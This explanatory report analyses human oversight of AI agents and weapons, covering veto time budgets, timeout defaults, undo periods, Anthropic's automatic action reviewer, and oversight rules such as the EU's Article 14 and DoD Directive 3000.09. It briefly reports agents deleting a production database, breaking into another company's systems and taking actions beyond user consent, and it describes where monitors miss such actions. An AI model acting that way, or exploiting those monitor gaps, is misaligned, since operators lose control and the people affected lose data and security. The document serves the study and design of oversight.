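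Checking a random sample is a good way to find common faults but not rare ones. If 5 per cent of 10,000 agents are doing something wrong, a random check of 100 will almost certainly include at least one. If only ten are, the same check has about a 10 per cent chance of finding any, and a supervisor would have to check roughly 2,600 agents to have a 95 per cent chance.

Alarms can cover every agent, but their errors add up. One false alarm per agent per day would come to about seven a minute. If each took 30 seconds to check, that would keep three or four people busy around the clock. Summaries are quicker to read, but they can omit important details, such as the instruction to wait that was missing from OpenClaw's summary.

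A mathematical proof is an unusually favourable case, because a wrong step in a draft harms nobody and a computer can check the finished result. People could trust the proof without watching any of the agents that produced it. But the check would not show what the agents did along the way. The proof could be correct even if one of them had broken into another company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

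## Choosing the time limit and what happens when it runs out

Nobody can watch 10,000 agents at once, and a single agent can delete a database in nine seconds. Designers therefore have to decide beforehand which actions wait for a person, how long they wait, and what the system does if nobody answers.

### A design procedure

The latency budget can be turned into four steps:

1. Estimate the available time, from the first sign a supervisor could notice to the last moment at which a stop still works. Use the fastest harm that is realistic.
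2. Test how well people judge the action with no time limit. No window can do better than this.
3. Measure the required time under realistic conditions, and use a slow response, such as the time within which 99 per cent of people finish, instead of the average.
4. Subtract the required time from the available time. If the margin is negative, change the design.

Designers can easily skip the second step. The programmers who checked an agent's code without a deadline fixed only 39 per cent of its silent defects, so a longer deadline would not have helped them.

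Suppose the supervisors on Mill Street have a median veto time of eight seconds, and 99 per cent of their vetoes take 32 seconds or less. The program gives them ten seconds, so a veto that takes 32 seconds would come 22 seconds too late. The designers can close that gap in three ways.

They can lengthen the window by having the program forecast the cable's temperature. If it sent its message 40 seconds ahead, the margin would be plus eight seconds. This works when trouble builds slowly enough to predict.

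They can also limit the action in advance, such as by forbidding the program to disconnect any street with a clinic or by capping each disconnection at five minutes. At PocketOS, the deletion would have been impossible if the credential had only allowed managing web domains. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes where a failure becomes visible from where its cause entered the system. At PocketOS the cause was the credential, and limiting its powers beforehand requires no reaction time.

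The third option is to automate the veto. A second program could check each proposed disconnection against a register of medical sites in a fraction of a second. This would have protected the clinic only if somebody had recorded that its generator was away for repair.

If none of the three is good enough and the harm would be unacceptable, Bainbridge's advice not to build the process still applies.

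### Proceed, refuse or move to a safe state

Even a generous window sometimes runs out without an answer, so every design needs a default at expiry.

| Default | When it suits | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | Waiting does more harm than an occasional wrong action | Missile defence during a mass attack | An absent supervisor counts as agreeing |
| Refuse | The action can wait | An unusually large trade | Useful work stops until somebody answers |
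| Safe state | Something is already in motion, and freezing it would be dangerous | An automated car that slows and stops | The "safe" state carries risks of its own |

A designer can choose between the first two by comparing their expected costs. Let p be the chance that an unanswered action is wrong, H the harm it would do if wrong, and B the cost of blocking it if it is right. Proceeding is cheaper when:

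p · H < (1 − p) · B

If one deletion in 1,000 is wrong and a wrong one costs $50,000, proceeding when time runs out costs $50 per deletion on average. Refusing is better as long as blocking a correct deletion costs less than about $50, which it usually will, since unwanted files can stay on a disk for another day. For an air-defense battery under missile attack, blocking a correct launch may lead to dozens of deaths.

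The value of p depends on why nobody answered. The supervisor's silence is some evidence that the action is safe if she read the alert and saw nothing wrong, but it is no evidence if she was asleep. A system that proceeds by default should therefore check that somebody is there, as level 3 cars check that the driver is awake.

A safe state takes more work to design than a refusal. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave both copies incomplete. To reach a safe state, it might have to finish or reverse the current step, save a record of what it has done and give up its credentials. The designers have to build and test that sequence before anyone needs it.

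### Delays and undo periods

A hold delays an action. Gmail, for example, can hold an email for up to 30 seconds after the user clicks Send. An undo period lets the action happen but keeps whatever is needed to reverse it.

The cloud provider Railway added a 48-hour delay after the PocketOS deletion. PocketOS would have needed far less time, because its founder raised the alarm within minutes. But 48 hours may be too short for a mistake that nobody notices. If an agent deleted a little-used volume at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the delay would run out on Sunday evening, before the office reopened.

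Whether people notice a mistake in time depends partly on the kind of delay. In an undo period, deleted data disappears from view immediately, and customers start to complain while the provider can still restore it. During a silent hold, everything keeps working until the deletion happens, so a hold needs an alert or the owner may learn of the mistake only when the data is gone. But a hold can stop harm that no undo period can reverse, such as an email that reveals a password.

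Waiting pays if it costs less than the loss it prevents:

value of waiting = chance of harm × size of loss × share of harm that the review catches

If an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $50,000 loss and review catches half of the harmful actions, waiting for review is worth up to $25 per action. That amount has to cover the cost of both the reviewer's time and the delay. If review caught only 13.6 per cent of harmful actions, as the 1,053 paid testers did, waiting would be worth up to $6.80.

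The same reasoning can set the length of a hold. In the table, the supervisor from the Mill Street calculation always judges correctly but is sometimes too slow. The risk is the same as before, and each second of waiting costs 10 cents.

| Length of hold | Vetoes in time | Expected loss | Cost of waiting | Total per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 64.5% | $17.80 | $1.00 | $18.80 |
| 20 s | 93.7% | $3.20 | $2.00 | $5.20 |
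| 30 s | 98.6% | $0.70 | $3.00 | $3.70 |
| 51 s | 99.9% | $0.10 | $5.10 | $5.20 |

The best hold is about 30 seconds. Extending it to 51 seconds catches a few more slow vetoes, but the harm from the extra delay outweighs the losses it prevents. If missing a veto would cause a larger loss, the best hold would be longer.

Delaying every action would be wasteful if only a few can do lasting harm. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, about 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. If only those were dangerous, a company that could identify them in advance could prevent the same loss by delaying about eight actions in every 1,000.

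### How an automatic reviewer hands cases back

According to Anthropic, Claude Code immediately runs actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file. It also makes edits inside the project without review, because developers normally keep earlier versions and can undo the edits. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to an automatic reviewer before they run.

The reviewer works in two stages. A quick, deliberately cautious check gives a yes or no, and a second check reasons at more length about only the actions that the first one flagged. On ordinary work by Anthropic's employees, the first check alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, while the two together blocked 0.4 per cent. However, adding the second check raised the miss rate from 6.6 to 17 per cent for actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. In most of the misses that Anthropic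 examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve something. The reviewer may also lack information showing where a command's details came from.

When an action is blocked, the agent first receives the refusal, the reason for it, and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for manual approval. If it is running without anyone at the screen, it ends the process instead.

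These limits rarely interrupt harmless work. If 0.4 per cent of harmless actions were blocked by mistake, each independently of the others, the chance of any three in a row all being blocked would be about 1 in 16 million, and it would take about 5,000 reviewed actions to reach 20 mistaken blocks. Real mistakes probably cluster, because an agent may try several versions of the same command. Even so, three blocks in a row suggest that the agent is persisting with something questionable, so it is sensible to involve a person at that point.

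The more serious weakness is that the limits count only blocks, so a harmful action that the reviewer allows doesn't bring the session closer to human review. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test in which 81 per cent of overreaching actions got through on tasks that were deliberately unclear about what the user had permitted.

The person who takes over also starts at a disadvantage, like a driver who has been watching a film. Three blocks are a good reason to be suspicious, but the user may not know what the agent has been doing for the past hour. The study with 1,053 testers doesn't show how well people handle such a handover, because those testers answered prompts throughout the session.

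For a few actions, Anthropic doesn't rely on anyone's judgement in the moment. The reviewer is meant never to approve sending a company's code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them must leave the automatic mode or run the command themselves.

### A five-second minimum before lethal action

*Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a 2026 essay by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a minimum review time of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the resulting attack.

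The rule would cover attacks on people, vehicles and ships when the decision isn't urgent. It would exempt systems that shoot down incoming projectiles, such as Trophy, which protects tanks from rockets and has only milliseconds to act. Commanders could also waive the minimum time for operational reasons, or require a longer one.

ARI bases the number on three kinds of evidence. The first is research on drivers who take back control from an automated car. ARI concludes that drivers need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness, and that extra time helps them less after about seven. But in the experiment with animated motorway clips, viewers could only count the cars in seven seconds and needed much longer to judge their speeds. Driving is also very different from deciding whether a boat is hostile.

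The second kind of evidence concerns the upper limit. ARI cites research in which delays of about ten seconds in updating positions made it significantly harder for soldiers to tell friend from enemy. The soldiers were working with old information. An operator who waits ten seconds while fresh information keeps arriving is in a different and probably better position, so this research doesn't show that ten seconds of review is too long.

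ARI's third piece of evidence is the RAF Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003. ARI uses the shorter of the published estimates, less than ten seconds. That could still be longer than the proposed minimum, and ARI accepts that the case doesn't prove five seconds would have saved the aircraft. The rule might not have applied anyway, because the battery's crew thought they were facing an incoming missile, and ARI would exempt the interception of incoming weapons.

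ARI's opening scenario shows how little a person may be able to check in five seconds. A naval officer sees a recommendation to attack a fast boat, with a confidence score of 94 per cent. She has no time to ask what the other 6 per cent covers, or whether the radio signal that the computer detected really came from that boat. If her review times matched those of the Mill Street supervisors, she would finish within five seconds only 22 per cent of the time. If ten recommendations arrived together, each with its own five-second clock, she would have half a second for each.

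The essay also leaves out what the weapon does if nobody responds within five seconds. If it fires, the rule guarantees a delay but doesn't ensure that anyone has judged whether it should fire. The rule protects people much more if the weapon has to wait for someone's approval, but most of that protection comes from requiring approval rather than from the five-second delay.

Inspectors could use a weapon's logs to check whether it met the proposed minimum time, which they couldn't do with a requirement for "judgment". The minimum would also rule out designs in which the recommendation and the attack are almost simultaneous. Five seconds is a defensible minimum for that purpose, but the evidence doesn't show that it is enough time to catch a mistake.

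ARI has also made a broader request. In a June 2026 letter to Congress, which ARI publicised, a coalition asked that a human operator approve each target with "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment".

### Article 14 and Directive 3000.09

Two of the best-known rules on human oversight are Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act and the US military's Directive 3000.09. Neither gives a number of seconds for human review.

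| | Article 14 | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | High-risk civilian AI systems | US weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions |
| Main requirement | People can oversee the system effectively while it is in use | Commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" |
| Stopping | A stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a safe halt | Clear procedures for switching functions off |
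| Minimum review time | None | None |
| Status | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Current text dates from January 2023; the White House ordered an update in June 2026 |

Article 14 requires developers to enable supervisors to understand a system's output, disregard or reverse it, and interrupt the system. Supervisors must also be able to stay aware that they may trust the system too much. When a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, at least two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The oversight measures must suit the system's risk and autonomy, and developers must work out for themselves how much time those measures take.

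The Mill Street program would probably count as high-risk, because the Act's list includes safety components in the electricity supply. A general coding agent like the one at PocketOS probably would not. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act's approach to oversight is ill-suited to systems meant to run largely on their own. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

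The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires a weapon to complete an attack within the period and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or request further input from the operator. This limits how long a weapon may keep acting, but it doesn't set a minimum time for an operator to judge a target. The directive's definition of operator-supervised weapons comes closer to setting a time margin, because it requires that operators be able to end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable, but the directive gives no method for testing whether they can.

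Under a U.S. military directive, senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. Operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or mass attacks don't need this approval if they target objects rather than people. An unnamed official, quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, said that under the directive a human had always been "in the loop". But the crew of a Patriot battery in automatic mode is only "on the loop", meaning that it can stop the system but doesn't approve each shot.

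The directive's wording may change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and yearly reviews after that. US Senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether the deadline left enough time to analyse the risk of friendly fire. The update was still pending in late July, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026).

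Congress has considered putting some of these requirements into law, which the Pentagon could not change on its own. A draft defence bill that a Senate committee finished in June would require a way to intervene in or end an attack, a fail-safe for manual control and records of how the system chose its targets. The provisions described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) include no minimum time.

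A separate bill from July would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a source that doesn't use AI, for the first five years after it became law. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) adds that missile defence would be exempt. This rule has an advantage over a fixed delay of, say, five seconds, which an operator can wait out without checking anything. It requires a specific check, so the review lasts at least as long as that check takes.

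A law that covers both power networks and exam marking can't sensibly set a single time limit. It could still require each developer to measure how much time people have to intervene and how much they need in the slowest cases, and to state what the system will do by default if time runs out. Nuclear regulators already ask for something similar when a plant relies on its operators to act by hand.

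### The competitive argument against delay

Militaries want AI partly for its speed. Stanley (2026), testifying for the Pentagon, told a House committee in May that AI had cut the time needed to coordinate targeting in the Middle East. But witnesses at a September hearing warned that human approval may no longer ensure control as the time to intervene shrinks (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

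The argument against a required delay is that an enemy may not have one. ARI acknowledges that a five-second minimum would put American forces at a disadvantage if China or Russia fielded weapons that attack at machine speed. A missile averaging one kilometre a second travels five kilometres in that time.

ARI replies that American systems already operate with delays, because data often arrives late from distant computers. This reply is weak because a required pause would usually add to those delays. ARI is more persuasive when it points out that Patriot and the Navy's Aegis leave people a few seconds to intervene even against very fast threats, and that ARI's rule exempts the most urgent cases.

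How much a pause matters also depends on how long the rest of the process takes. If planning a strike takes ten minutes, five more seconds lengthen it by less than 1 per cent. If AI has cut the planning from an hour to ten minutes, commanders could spend a minute on review and still keep 98 per cent of the time saved. In a duel between two ships that have just detected each other, the same minute could be fatal. The competitive argument is therefore strong for a narrow set of encounters, but it doesn't justify limiting review to 20 seconds when the target will still be there the next day.

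Companies face a milder version of this pressure. Anthropic reports that, among its business customers, people who use the automatic reviewer complete about 25 per cent more proposed code changes. This may be because the most productive developers switched first, but a firm that makes its staff approve every command could reasonably worry about falling behind. It can avoid most of the slowdown by delaying only the few irreversible actions.

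A rule that makes everyone pause removes the disadvantage of pausing alone. When a circuit breaker halts a stock market, no firm trading there loses business to a rival that kept going. Countries have no similar authority above them to impose a pause, so they would have to agree on one. Each would also have to check that the other's weapons waited, which is difficult because a software update could remove the delay.
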